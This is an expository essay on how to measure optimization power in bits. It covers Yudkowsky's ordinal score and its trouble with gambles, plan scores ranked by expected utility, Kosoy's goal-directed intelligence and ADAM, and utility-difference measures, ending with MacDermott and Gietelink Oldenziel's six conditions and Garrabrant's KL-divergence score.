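Averaging ranks every gamble correctly for someone whose utilities are the ordinal scores or a rescaled version of them. Such a match would be an unlikely coincidence, because the scores depend on the default distribution. Suppose X7 becomes rarer, with a default probability of 1/64, while the chance of X6 or better stays at 1/4 and the chance of X4 or better at 1/2. The gamble now averages 3.5 bits and X6 still scores 2, though nobody's preferences have changed.

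We can still trust the average to compare two gambles when one is at least as likely as the other to reach or exceed each level of the ordering. An even chance of X5 or X7 is better than an even chance of X4 or X7 whatever the utilities are, and its average is never lower. Most real choices don't meet this condition. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair ranks five states from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the five states are equally likely by default, the first action averages 1.02 bits and the second averages 1.39, but someone for whom A means bankruptcy would still choose the first.

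Altair thinks this is a problem for agents, which have to choose between actions with uncertain results, but not for optimization in general. In natural selection, mutations arise and some die out, without anything having to decide how much better E is than D. This is a fair defence of the ordinal score as a description of what happened, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the average score to choose between two actions.

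### Counting mixtures as outcomes

We could try to repair the measure by treating each gamble as an outcome. The new outcome set would contain every probability distribution over X0 to X7. We would rank these gambles by expected utility, spread the reference measure evenly over them, and score each one by the share of gambles at least as good.

Getting X7 for certain is a single point in this set, and every other mixture is worse. A single point makes up a zero share of the set, so X7's score rises from 3 bits to infinity. Mixtures close to X7 also score very highly. If X7 has a utility of 1 and all the other outcomes have a utility of 0, the share of mixtures that give X7 a probability of at least t is (1 − t)⁷.

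| Probability of X7 | Score over mixtures (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 90% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 46.5 |
| 99.9% | 69.8 |
| 100% | infinite |

Averaging now gives absurd results. Suppose a gamble yields X7 with a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and otherwise yields X0. X7's score is infinite, and any positive fraction of infinity is infinite, so the gamble scores more than getting X6 for certain, even though almost every mixture is better than the gamble. Armstrong concluded that no rule like averaging can extend the score to gambles. We have to include the mixtures in the set of outcomes from the start. But a Bayesian would normally treat a mixture as uncertainty about which outcome will happen, not as another outcome.

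One commenter replied that an infinite score for X7 is reasonable because nobody in the real world achieves absolute certainty. That is true, but the finite scores in the table are strange too. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds as many bits as going from 0% to 90%. This happens because we spread the weights evenly over the mixtures, which we have no particular reason to do.

The same commenter said that nobody should have expected averaging to work for mixtures. If we score each gamble directly by the share of gambles with at least as much expected utility, a gamble with a tiny chance of X7 gets a low score, as it should. This answers Armstrong's absurd case, but it requires a utility function and a measure over gambles.

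Another reply was that most mixtures aren't available. There may be one output that leads to X4 and another that leads to X7, but none that gives an even chance of the two. On this view, we should score the outputs or plans that the optimizer can choose, which is close to what Yudkowsky suggested for uncertain results.

### Adding scores across tasks

An optimizer's scores on separate tasks can be added if a joint result counts only when it is at least as good as the achieved result on every task. Suppose an optimizer reaches X6 on one task, for 2 bits, and X7 on another, for 3 bits. Only two of the 64 possible pairs meet this condition, the achieved pair and X7 on both tasks, so the joint score is 5 bits, the sum of the two scores.

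If we instead rank the pairs by total utility, with X0 to X7 worth 0 to 7, the achieved total is 13. Three pairs reach that total, because X7 on the first task and X6 on the second is now just as good, so the joint score is 4.4 bits. Under a ranking like this, the sum of the separate scores is never lower than the joint score, because any pair that is at least as good on both tasks also has at least as high a total utility.

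The same issue arises when statisticians combine the results of several studies. Greenland and Rafi had called S-values additive in preprints of an earlier article, and corrected this: the combined information from independent tests is generally less than the sum. Their procedure, known as Fisher's method, adds up the S-values and then asks how often a total that large would occur by chance. If S is the total in nats over K independent tasks with no ties, the tail probability is

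e⁻ˢ (1 + S + S²/2! + … + Sᴷ⁻¹/(K − 1)!)

and its negative base-two logarithm is the combined score.

| Tasks | Score on each (bits) | Sum (bits) | Combined score by Fisher's method (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 14.4 | 1.1 |

The last row is what we would expect from blind draws. Ten of them total 14.4 bits on average, and a total at least that high occurs by chance 46% of the time. The third row shows how much the joint ordering matters even when an optimizer does well on every result. The chance that all ten results are in the best eighth is one in a billion, while the chance that their scores total at least 30 bits is about one in 320.

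The sum is right if every task has to go at least this well, as with ten parts of a machine that won't run unless they all work. Fisher's method is more appropriate if a very good result on one task makes up for a poor one on another. With only a few possible outcomes, we should count the pairs directly, because ties make Fisher's method give too few bits. For X6 and X7 it gives 2.8 bits, while ranking the pairs by total score and counting gives 4.4.

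Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent under the default distribution. Suppose two thermometers in the same room each show a temperature in the best eighth of the range. Adding their scores gives 6 bits, but if the thermometers always agree, the chance of both readings is 1/8, so the joint score is 3 bits. Fisher's method would also overstate the score. Less extreme dependence is easy to miss. For example, a company might score highly in ten markets because the whole economy was growing.

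### Total bits and bits per run

The commenter with the puzzle-solving robot was bothered that its total score grows with every run even though it gets no better at puzzles. If the robot always reaches X7, it scores 3 bits on each run. The runs are independent systems, so their scores add up to 6 bits after two runs and 300 after a hundred.

The commenter answered by separating two quantities. "Optimization pressure exerted" is the number of bits the robot actually applied, which grows with every run. "Optimization power" is the average number of bits we should expect from one run, which stays at 3. Optimization power is the quantity to use when comparing robots. Optimization pressure can be useful if all the runs are part of a larger result that we care about, such as a hundred families' tidy rooms. The commenter has the same intuition about people, that playing more games of chess adds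 to what a person has done in the world, but that simulating the same person a hundred times in the same universe wouldn't make them a hundred times as powerful.

Yudkowsky discusses a similar case in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has to find good moves afresh in every game, but its programmers had to do their work only once. People judging how impressive the games are tend to give all of them together no more credit than they would give for writing the program. So besides the total and the average per game, we might want a score for the program itself, which wouldn't change as it played more games. The outcomes would be possible programs, ordered by playing strength.

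A blind draw's average score also distorts totals the most, because it adds up over runs. A robot that leaves the puzzle in a random state scores 1.09 bits per run on average, so after a thousand runs it has about 1,090 bits, more than a perfect robot scores in 360 runs. If we subtract 1.09 bits for each run, the random robot's expected total stays at zero and the perfect robot gains 1.91 bits per run.

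We also need to scramble the puzzle between runs. If the puzzle is already in X7 and the robot leaves it there, the robot has added nothing, but we would credit it with another 3 bits if we still used the eight equally likely states as the default.

Even a correct total doesn't show whether the optimizer ever did anything difficult. Ten poems that are each in the best half of what a writer might have produced total 10 bits, the same as a single poem in the best 1,024th, though people may want to read only the single poem.

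## Ranking plans by expected utility

Yudkowsky's own way to handle gambles, which takes up only a few lines in each of the 2008 posts, is to score the plan instead of the outcome. In *Optimization* he simply counts the plans that do at least as well in expected utility, and in *Measuring Optimization Power* he allows the plans to have different weights. In the notation we used for outcomes,

plan score of π = −log₂ ν{π′ : E[U | π′] ≥ E[U | π]}

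where π is the chosen plan, E[U | π] is its expected utility, and ν is a reference measure over plans, with weights that add up to 1.

If we know exactly which outcome each plan leads to, this score is the same as the ordinal score with random plans as the default distribution.

### Ten choices

Suppose the leader of a mountain expedition has to make ten choices, each between a right and a wrong option. The leader cares only about reaching the summit, and each right choice adds ten percentage points to the chance of doing so. We weight the 1,024 possible plans equally.

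| Right choices | Chance of reaching the summit | Plans at least as good | Plan score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 90% | 11 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 56 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 70% | 176 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 638 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0% | 1,024 | 0 |

A leader who gets nine choices right scores 6.5 bits, because one plan has all ten right and ten plans have nine right. The score is the same whether the expedition succeeds or a storm turns it back. The ordinal score would instead be 1 bit for reaching the summit and zero for failing, since a random plan succeeds half the time.

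Ranking plans by expected utility also removes the 23.3 bits that the ordinal score gave the lottery winner for a lucky ticket. Before the draw, every ticket has the same expected utility, so choosing any of them scores zero. A plan that gives an even chance of X4 or X7 now ranks above or below a guaranteed X6 depending on the utilities of the three outcomes, as it should.

The utilities also determine how much a mistake lowers the score. If the leader's one wrong choice matters less than any other, the plan is the second best of 1,024 and scores 9 bits. If that choice matters more than the other nine combined, all 512 plans with the correct choice rank higher, and the plan scores just under 1 bit.

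Luck can still affect the score in one way. A leader who makes each choice by flipping a coin might happen to pick the best plan and score 10 bits, though the average score is only 1.1 bits. But a plan is a complete rule for what an agent will do, so we could say the leader's real plan was to follow the coins. That plan has a 50% chance of success and scores 0.7 bits every time.

We can also score objects by the expected utility of having them. Yudkowsky uses this to explain how a Toyota Corolla can be optimized even though its owner values it for its uses and cares little about the car itself. Expected utility also ranks a working rocket on the launch pad well above a wreck, because the rocket will probably bring its samples home. It ranked no higher than a wreck when we looked only at whether the samples were on Earth.

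### Which plans to count

We still need a reference measure, but over plans instead of outcomes. Suppose lottery tickets cost more than they return on average. If there are ten million ticket numbers and we count buying each one as a separate plan, then not buying a ticket is the best of 10,000,001 plans and scores 23.3 bits. If we list only "buy a ticket" and "don't buy a ticket", the same decision scores 1 bit.

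The expedition has the same problem. Suppose the first choice is between good and bad ropes, and three shops sell identical bad ropes while one sells good ones. If we count each shop as a separate option, there are 2,048 plans, and a leader who buys good ropes and makes one mistake elsewhere now scores 7.3 bits. If three shops sell good ropes and one sells bad ones, the same leader scores 6.0 bits.

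We could treat plans with the same consequences as one plan, but it's not obvious which plans to merge. All plans with nine right choices have the same chance of success. If we merge all plans with the same number of right choices, only 11 plans remain and the leader's score falls to 2.5 bits.

Equal weights also give too much credit for repetition. A machine that has to press the left of two buttons once a minute scores 1,000 bits for doing so for 1,000 minutes and 2,000 bits for 2,000 minutes, even though the rule "always press left" is the same in both cases.

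### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, deals with these problems by giving simple plans more weight. Kosoy calls plans policies, and defines the goal-directed intelligence of a policy π, for a given utility function and given beliefs about the world, as

g(π) = −log₂ Pr( E[U | π′] ≥ E[U | π] )

where π′ is a policy drawn at random from a prior ξ. This is Yudkowsky's plan score with ξ as the reference measure. Kosoy suggests using a simplicity prior, such as the Solomonoff prior, which gives most of the weight to policies with short programs.

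"Always press left" has a short program, so it scores only a few bits however long the machine runs. The lottery score also becomes more reasonable. Naming one of ten million tickets takes about 23 bits, so each policy of buying a particular ticket gets very little weight, and all of them together weigh about as much as a single policy of buying any ticket. Splitting a policy into many equivalent versions therefore hardly changes the score.

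Kosoy originally defined the measure by complexity rather than probability. The score was the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as the observed one. The probability version adds up the weights of all such policies, so it can give a lower score. Suppose the shortest program has 50 bits and 1,024 other policies that do at least as well have 55-bit programs. All 1,025 policies together have 33 times the weight of the policy with the shortest program, so the score falls from 50 bits to about 45.

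Kosoy noted that Yudkowsky's measure with a universal prior is "essentially the same" as this definition if we hold the utility function and beliefs fixed and treat the policy as the outcome. The universal prior is the Solomonoff prior, and the comparison is with the version of the definition that puts no limit on computing time.

Without such a limit, even difficult tasks can receive low scores. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that playing checkers requires no optimization power, since a program can play provably correct checkers. Another replied that finding a solution still takes optimization even if somebody already has one. Under an unbounded simplicity prior, the first commenter is nearly right. A short program could play perfectly by searching every possible game, so no checkers player can score more bits than that program's length.

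Kosoy's bounded version also penalizes computation. The penalty for a policy combines the length of its program with the time and memory needed to prepare and run it, roughly as we might add up the resources used to train and run a neural network. Time enters as a logarithm, so searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to the penalty as writing the right n bits into the program.

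Suppose a puzzle has a single 1,000-bit solution, and a 200-bit program can find it by trying every possibility. In the unbounded version, solving the puzzle scores at most 200 bits. In the bounded version, if we add one bit to a program's length for each doubling of its running time and ignore memory, this search totals about 1,200 bits, while a program with the solution written into it totals about 1,000. But if a 300-bit program can find the solution in 2³⁰ steps, its total is 330 bits, so solving the puzzle scores at most 330 bits, even if no one has discovered that program yet.

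Any program we find that does at least as well as the optimizer puts an upper limit on the score, but failing to find one doesn't give us a lower limit. We can't calculate the unbounded score exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task.

### When we don't know the goal

So far we have assumed a utility function. One fitted to a machine's behaviour afterwards has the same problem as an ordering fitted after the fact, and Kosoy's full definition has a similar remedy, which is to charge for the description of the goal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the probability version is

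g′(π) = sup { −log₂ Pr( E[U | π′] ≥ E[U | π] ) − K(U, M) }

where "sup" means the highest value we can reach, or approach, by varying U and M. M is a universal computer that determines the agent's beliefs, since the agent considers a world more likely if M can produce it with a shorter program. K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to describe the utility function and the computer together.

The simplicity prior is needed to keep a goal that merely restates a machine's actions from scoring highly. Suppose a 1,000-bit program makes a machine take a million left-or-right actions, and we propose that its goal was to take exactly those actions. We can describe this goal in about 1,000 bits by quoting the program. If we gave equal weight to every sequence of actions, the machine would score a million bits, or 999,000 after we subtract the length of the goal's description. Under a simplicity prior,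 it scores at most about 1,000 bits before the subtraction and so roughly zero after it. A high score therefore requires a goal much simpler than the policy.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the complexity version the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. A policy's ADAM score can't exceed the length of its own program by more than a fixed constant, so Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run, scores infinitely many bits. Kosoy slightly prefers the complexity version because more is known about it. Whether the two versions always agree to within a constant is an open problem.

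Behaviour generated by coin flips can take many bits to describe, but it is unlikely to score highly because it is unlikely to do well at any simple goal. Kosoy conjectures that if a program generates policies at random, their average score can't exceed the length of that program by more than a constant.

Shane Legg and Hutter had earlier measured a policy's intelligence by its expected utility under a Solomonoff prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that their measure depends heavily on which universal computer defines the prior. With a badly chosen computer, even AIXI might repeat a single action forever because the prior makes disaster seem likely after any other action. ADAM scores, like description lengths, change only by a constant when we switch computers, though the constant may be larger than a simple agent's whole score. The beliefs still matter if we fix them in advance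 instead of searching over M.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well we can predict a decision by assuming that whoever made it was optimizing a given utility function. This method doesn't involve counting policies.

### A judge who knows less than the agent

Ranking plans by expected utility requires probabilities. Yudkowsky assumes the judge uses probabilities they believe to be true, and warns in *Optimization* that a smarter mind may have better ones. If it does, the judge will underestimate that mind's optimization power.

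Suppose the expedition leader gets all ten choices right. The leader's score depends on what the judge knows about them.

| What the judge believes | Leader's score (bits) | Successes the judge expects in 20 expeditions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about all ten choices | 10 | 20 |
| Has no opinion about two | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong about two | 4.2 | 16 |
| Has no opinion about any | 0 | 10 |

A judge with no opinion about a choice gives both options the same expected utility, so four plans tie for best in the second row and all 1,024 tie in the last. The leader's score falls far more when the judge is wrong about two choices than when the judge has no opinion about them, because a mistaken judge thinks 55 other plans are at least as good as the leader's.

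According to Yudkowsky, the main sign of this problem is that a mind consistently achieves higher average utility than the judge expected from its plans. If the leader uses the same plan for 20 expeditions and they all succeed, the judge who was wrong about two choices should become suspicious, because that judge gave each expedition an 80% chance of success, which makes the chance of 20 successes only about 1%. The judge with no opinion about two choices has less reason to worry, because that judge's estimate of 90% per expedition makes the chance about 12%.

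A plan can do better than expected even if the judge ranked the plans correctly. If the weather was milder than the judge assumed, every plan might have done better, and the leader's score wouldn't change. To check the ranking, we would need to try some of the other plans too.

A judge can also overrate an agent that makes the same mistakes as the judge. If the leader and the judge are both wrong about the same two choices, the judge gives the leader's plan 10 bits when the correct score is 4.2. The expeditions then fail more often than the judge expects.

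Kosoy's full definition lets us attribute to the agent whatever beliefs make sense of its behaviour, as long as they are simple enough to describe. This is fairer to an agent that knows more than we do, but it also gives full credit to an agent that plans well from inaccurate beliefs. We should use the agent's beliefs to measure how well it reasons, and the most accurate probabilities available to measure how good its plan is.

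*Measuring Optimization Power* suggests that we could measure a plan's consequences repeatedly instead of relying on a judge's probabilities. We would have to do the same for the plans we compare it with. Suppose we know that the leader's plan succeeds 90% of the time, and we try a thousand random plans once each. About half succeed. If we assume those plans work 100% of the time, we will conclude that about half of all plans are better than the leader's, which gives a score of about 1 bit instead of 6.5. We therefore need to try each plan enough times to tell good plans from lucky ones.

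### The size of the gain

The sizes of the utilities affect the plan score only through the ranking of the plans. Suppose that on another mountain the chance of success is 50% if every choice is wrong and only 50.001% if every choice is right. Choosing at random would barely lower the leader's chance of success, but the best plan still scores 10 bits.

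## Measures that use the size of utility differences

Suppose two investors each face three equally likely results. The first could end up with nothing, $9 million or $10 million, and the second with nothing, $1 million or $10 million. Both get the middle result. Two of the three results are at least that good, so each investor has an ordinal score of 0.58 bits, even though the first investor's $9 million is close to the best result and the second's $1 million is close to the worst.

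*Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a similar comparison to argue for a measure that takes utilities into account. The plan score is not enough, because it uses utilities only to rank the plans.

Utilities have no natural unit or zero point, so any repair should give a score that doesn't depend on which ones we choose. If the investors' utilities equal their money, the score should be the same whether we count in dollars or cents, and whether we count from zero or from what they had last year. A win can therefore be enormous only relative to other differences in the same utility function. Some of the proposals below violate this constraint, and the rest have other problems.

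### Growth in expected utility

In 2012 Altair proposed measuring optimization by how fast expected utility grows. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls, and he wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, because he thought optimizers naturally use their gains to make further gains. This led him to

growth score = (rate of change of E[U]) / |E[U]|

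where the bars mean that we ignore a minus sign. Without them, a process that made a negative expected utility even worse would get a positive score.

To compare this with measures that use a default distribution, *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) replaces the rate of change with the difference between the achieved and default expected utilities. If X0 to X7 are equally likely by default and have utilities 0 to 7, the default expected utility is 3.5. A process that always produces X6 scores (6 − 3.5)/3.5, or about 0.71. Adding 100 to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but reduces the score to 2.5/103.5, or about 0.02. Subtracting 3.5 from every utility instead makes the default expected utility zero, so the score is undefined.

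Altair was aware of the problem and suggested that utility might have a natural zero. An agent with no resources can't do anything, so he proposed treating that condition as zero utility. A commenter replied that he was confusing the utility of the present state with the resources for improving later ones. I think the commenter was right. A parent who spends their last savings on a child's operation may have no resources left but value the result very highly.

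Another commenter suggested dividing instead by the standard deviation of the utilities, which measures how widely they vary. Shifting all the utilities doesn't change their standard deviation, and rescaling them changes the standard deviation and the gain by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

### The share of utility above the worst outcome

The ordinal score depends on what share of the default probability lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried asking instead what share of the default expected utility comes from those outcomes. To avoid depending on the zero point, they measured each utility from that of the worst outcome, w:

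share score of x = −log₂ ( Σ p(y)(U(y) − U(w)) over y ≽ x / Σ p(y)(U(y) − U(w)) over all y )

Here p is the default distribution. For X6, the numerator includes the utilities 6 and 7, and the denominator includes 0 to 7, so the share is 13/28 and the score is 1.11 bits. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score.

The two researchers rejected the measure because it depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome can't happen. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says that adding a made-up outcome with very low utility and zero probability can make the score arbitrarily low. We can check this by adding such an outcome to the original eight.

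| Utility of the impossible outcome | Share score of X6 (bits) |
|---|---|
| None added | 1.11 |
| −10 | 1.71 |
| −100 | 1.96 |
| −1,000 | 2.00 |

The claim is wrong because the score rises towards 2 bits, the ordinal score of X6. Measured from −1,000, the eight real outcomes are worth between 1,000 and 1,007. These values are nearly equal, so the tail's share of the utility is almost the same as its share of the probability. This happens with any utilities. The outcomes in the tail are better than average, so their share of the utility is at least as large as their share of the probability, and lowering the worst utility can only bring the two shares closer together.

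The accompanying explanation is that once a terrible outcome is possible, nearly all the expected utility comes from avoiding it, which everyone is certain to do. This would be correct for a different measure, the logarithm of the ratio between the achieved and default utilities, both measured from the worst outcome. For X6 that ratio is 6/3.5, which gives 0.78 bits, and adding an outcome worth −1,000 reduces the measure to 0.004 bits.

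The researchers were still right to reject the share score, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect it. The score also has a more basic fault, which is that it fails to distinguish the cases that motivated it. The worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum, so the second-worst outcome always has a 100% share and a score of zero bits. Both investors got the second-worst of three results, so both score zero.

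It can give an outcome a lower score when that outcome's utility is higher. If X7 is worth 7, it provides a quarter of the default expected utility and scores 2 bits. If it is worth 1,000 and the other utilities stay the same, it provides 98% of the default expected utility and scores 0.03 bits. Raising an outcome's utility adds the same amount to both sums, so unless the outcome's share is already 100%, its share rises and its score falls.

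### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility to bits in another way. In an efficient code, likely outcomes have short descriptions and unlikely ones have long descriptions. An outcome with probability q takes −log₂ q bits. We can therefore construct a distribution in which better outcomes are more likely, and use it to choose the code:

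q(x) = 2^(αU(x)) / Σ 2^(αU(y))

The sum is over all outcomes, and α is any positive number. Describing x then takes

log₂ Σ 2^(αU(y)) − αU(x)

bits. The first term is the same for every outcome, so each additional unit of utility shortens the description by α bits, and maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected length of the description. In Wentworth's example, a code designed for worlds that contain a house needs more bits to describe a pile of lumber, so building the house makes the world easier to describe.

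With utilities 0 to 7 and α = 1, X4 takes 3.99 bits to describe and X6 takes 1.99, so moving from X4 to X6 saves 2 bits. But if we multiply every utility by ten, the same move saves 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that these bits are just units of utility. We could cancel the change by dividing α by ten, but the utility function doesn't determine which α to start with.

Wentworth pointed out this freedom himself, and his aim wasn't to score optimizers. He wanted to interpret an agent with any utility function as trying to make the world resemble a particular model. The average description length is the entropy of the achieved distribution plus its KL divergence from q, so if the entropy can't change, the agent can only bring the world closer to q. (If utility has no upper limit, as when an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, the probabilities may not add up to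 a finite total. Wentworth then compares the lengths of two descriptions, in which the infinite parts cancel.)

In the comments, one reader imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states, of which they hate a random quarter and like the rest. Describing one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so getting what they want saves only 0.42 bits, however much they hate the others. Wentworth considered this an advantage, because the reader has a large target that takes little optimization to hit, and the size of the change in utility is arbitrary since we can rescale it. The reader answered that the size can matter within a single utility function. If they like some states twice as much as others, it makes a difference whether a hated state is worth 0 or −100.

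The 0.42 bits in this exchange is the ordinal score of a liked state. Wentworth's formula gives this value only as α becomes very large, when the code no longer allows for the hated states. With a moderate α, the number of bits saved depends on α, so we again have to choose a unit.

### The rarity of the new expected utility

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed what they called the "obvious" measure. We calculate the expected utility after optimization, then the probability that a single draw from the default distribution would have at least that utility. If default utilities are normally distributed and optimization raises expected utility by one standard deviation, that probability is about 16%, or 2.7 bits.

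This measure matches Yudkowsky's when the outcome is certain, so both investors still score 0.58 bits, but the two can differ for gambles. Someone replied to the commenter that they were the same measure, since this one uses only the order of the outcomes, and the commenter agreed. Suppose a process has an even chance of X4 or X7. If the utilities run from 0 to 7, its expected utility is 5.5. Two of the eight outcomes reach that level, so the gamble scores 2 bits. If X7 is instead worth ten trillion, only X7 reaches the expected utility, and the gamble scores 3 bits. Its average score under Yudkowsky's measure is 2 bits in both cases.

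Unlike averaging, this measure never ranks a worse gamble above a better one, but its score changes in jumps. Any expected utility above 6 and up to 7 scores 3 bits, so improving from 6.1 to 6.9 does not raise the score. The measure also gives 1 bit for leaving the default distribution unchanged, because half the outcomes are better than the default average of 3.5.

### Six conditions

After these attempts, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure. It takes a default distribution, an achieved distribution and a utility function, and there are finitely many outcomes. They listed six formal conditions:

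1. The score is continuous, so it doesn't jump when the probabilities or utilities change slightly.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number doesn't change it.
3. Adding a constant to all the utilities doesn't change it.
4. It is zero if the expected utility is the same as under the default.
5. A higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
6. The score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts.

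The sixth condition comes from an analogy with information theory, in which the entropy of a distribution is the average information carried by its outcomes. A measure that satisfies it gives a score to each outcome as well as to each distribution. The researchers also had an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". The measure should provide information that expected utility doesn't, and it shouldn't depend on outcomes that can't happen.

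They proved that very few measures can meet the first six conditions and also the seventh. To see why, let f(x) be the score for getting outcome x with certainty, with the default distribution and utilities held fixed. Any achieved distribution is a mixture of distributions that each give one outcome with certainty, so condition 6 makes its score the expected value of f under the achieved probabilities, and f works like a utility function.

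Next we use condition 5 to show that f is the original utility function in different units. With utilities 0 to 7, getting X6 for certain has the same expected utility as a 6/7 chance of X7 and a 1/7 chance of X0. The two options must have the same score. If one scored higher, we could make it very slightly worse, so that it had the lower expected utility but still the higher score, which condition 5 forbids. Therefore

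f(X6) = (6/7) f(X7) + (1/7) f(X0)

and X6 is six-sevenths of the way from X0 to X7 under f, just as it is under U. The same argument applies to every other outcome, so f(x) = αU(x) + β for some positive α. (This is part of a standard theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, who showed that preferences between gambles determine a utility function up to its unit and zero point.)

Condition 4 says that the default distribution scores zero, which determines β. The score becomes

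score = (E_a[U] − E_p[U]) / s

where a is the achieved distribution, p is the default and s = 1/α. Conditions 2 and 3 require s to grow in proportion to the utilities when we rescale them and to stay the same when we shift them. Condition 1 requires it to vary continuously. Otherwise s can be any positive quantity that depends only on the default distribution and the utilities, so the score is always the gain in expected utility, measured in some unit.

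We have to leave out anyone who is indifferent between all outcomes. If we included them, conditions 1 and 4 would require the score to approach zero as we shrink a set of utilities towards zero, while condition 2 would keep it constant. Every score would then have to be zero, which contradicts condition 5.

Here are three possible units, applied to the eight outcomes with utilities 0 to 7.

| Unit | X4 | X6 | X7 |
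|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best and worst outcomes (7) | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gap between the best outcome and the default average (3.5) | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the default utilities (2.29) | 0.22 | 1.09 | 1.53 |

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested the last two and advised giving up on bits altogether. The second is easy to interpret because it gives the share of the possible improvement that the optimizer achieved, but adding a wonderful but impossible outcome lowers every positive score. Impossible outcomes don't affect the measure based on the standard deviation. It places the first investor 0.59 standard deviations above average and the second 0.59 below, which seems a fair description of their results. It doesn't work if the default distribution makes one outcome certain, because the standard deviation is then zero.

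These measures treat rare outcomes very differently from the ordinal score. Suppose an optimizer guarantees success at a pass-or-fail task. It scores about 10 bits on the ordinal measure if the default chance of success was one in a thousand, and about 20 if it was one in a million. If the gain in expected utility is divided by the gap between the best and worst outcomes, the scores are 0.999 and 0.999999. If the gain is divided by the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution, they are about 32 and 1,000, so this score also rises with rarity, but much faster than the score in bits.

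MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider the proof moderately strong evidence that no measure satisfying all six conditions will be interesting. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a clever choice of s might still be useful. The average ordinal score and the four proposals described before the proof each break at least one condition.

| Measure | Conditions it breaks |
|---|---|
| Average ordinal score | 1, 4 and 5 |
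| Growth score | 3 |
| Share score | 1, 4 and 5 |
| Bits saved in Wentworth's code, with a fixed α | 2 |
| Rarity of the new expected utility | 1, 4, 5 and 6 |

The ordinal and share scores break condition 1 because of ties. If we gradually raise the utility of X5 until it equals that of X6, X5 suddenly joins the tail, and the ordinal score of X6 drops from 2 bits to 1.42. They break condition 4 because a blind draw from the eight outcomes averages 1.09 bits on the ordinal measure and 0.54 on the share measure. They also break condition 5, as shown by an example from *Optimisation Measures* with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3, and an even chance of the best or worst has an expected utility of only 2. Yet the gamble scores higher on both measures, averaging 0.79 bits against 0.58 on the ordinal measure and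 0.40 against zero on the share measure.

A reader of the post who wants to maximize income objected to the conditions by imagining a choice between a menial job and robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. The job pays more, so conditions 4 and 5 give it the higher score, though the robbery is surely harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. The disagreement is about whether to measure how hard an outcome is to achieve or how useful it is. Using the ordinal score wouldn't resolve the reader's objection, because it also ranks the higher-paying job above the robbery.

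### The least change that does as well

Scott Garrabrant, one of the authors of *Embedded Agency*, suggested giving up condition 6. We start with a measure of how much a process has disturbed the world, whether for better or worse, and ask for the smallest disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high. If the actual disturbance was larger, the rest was wasted motion. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score is

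Garrabrant's score = min D(P‖p), over all distributions P with E_P[U] ≥ E_a[U]

Suppose a process always produces X6, which has a utility of 6. Its distribution is 3 bits from the default. A distribution that gives X7 a probability of 49%, X6 25%, X5 13% and so on, with each outcome about half as likely as the next better one, also has an average utility of 6, but it is only 1.01 bits from the default. No other distribution with an average utility of at least 6 is closer, so the process scores 1.01 bits.

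In general, the closest distribution has the form

P*(y) = p(y) 2^(λU(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and we choose λ so that the expected utility equals the target, c. For any other distribution P with an expected utility of at least c,

D(P‖p) = D(P‖P*) + λE_P[U] − log₂ Z

The first term on the right can't be negative and the second is at least λc, so D(P‖p) is at least λc − log₂ Z, which is the divergence of P*.

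P* is Wentworth's distribution with the default probabilities built in, and λ plays the role of α, except that we don't have to choose its value. If we multiply the utilities by ten, the λ that reaches the target is a tenth as large, and the score stays the same.

The ordinal score turns out to be a least divergence too, but with a stricter requirement. Garrabrant's score asks only for an average at least as good as the achieved one, while the ordinal score asks for a guarantee. Suppose we want to be certain of getting x or something better, and let t be the tail probability of x. Let T be the default distribution restricted to that tail, which gives each outcome in it a probability of p(y)/t. Any distribution P that never leaves the tail has

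D(P‖p) = D(P‖T) − log₂ t

Since D(P‖T) is zero when P = T and positive otherwise, the smallest possible divergence is −log₂ t, the ordinal score of x.

A distribution that guarantees an outcome at least as good as x has an expected utility at least as high as x's, so Garrabrant's score for a guaranteed outcome can't exceed its ordinal score. The table compares the measures for the eight outcomes with utilities 0 to 7.

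| Certain outcome | Ordinal score (bits) | Share score (bits) | Garrabrant's score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X4 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| X6 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| X7 | 3 | 2.00 | 3 |

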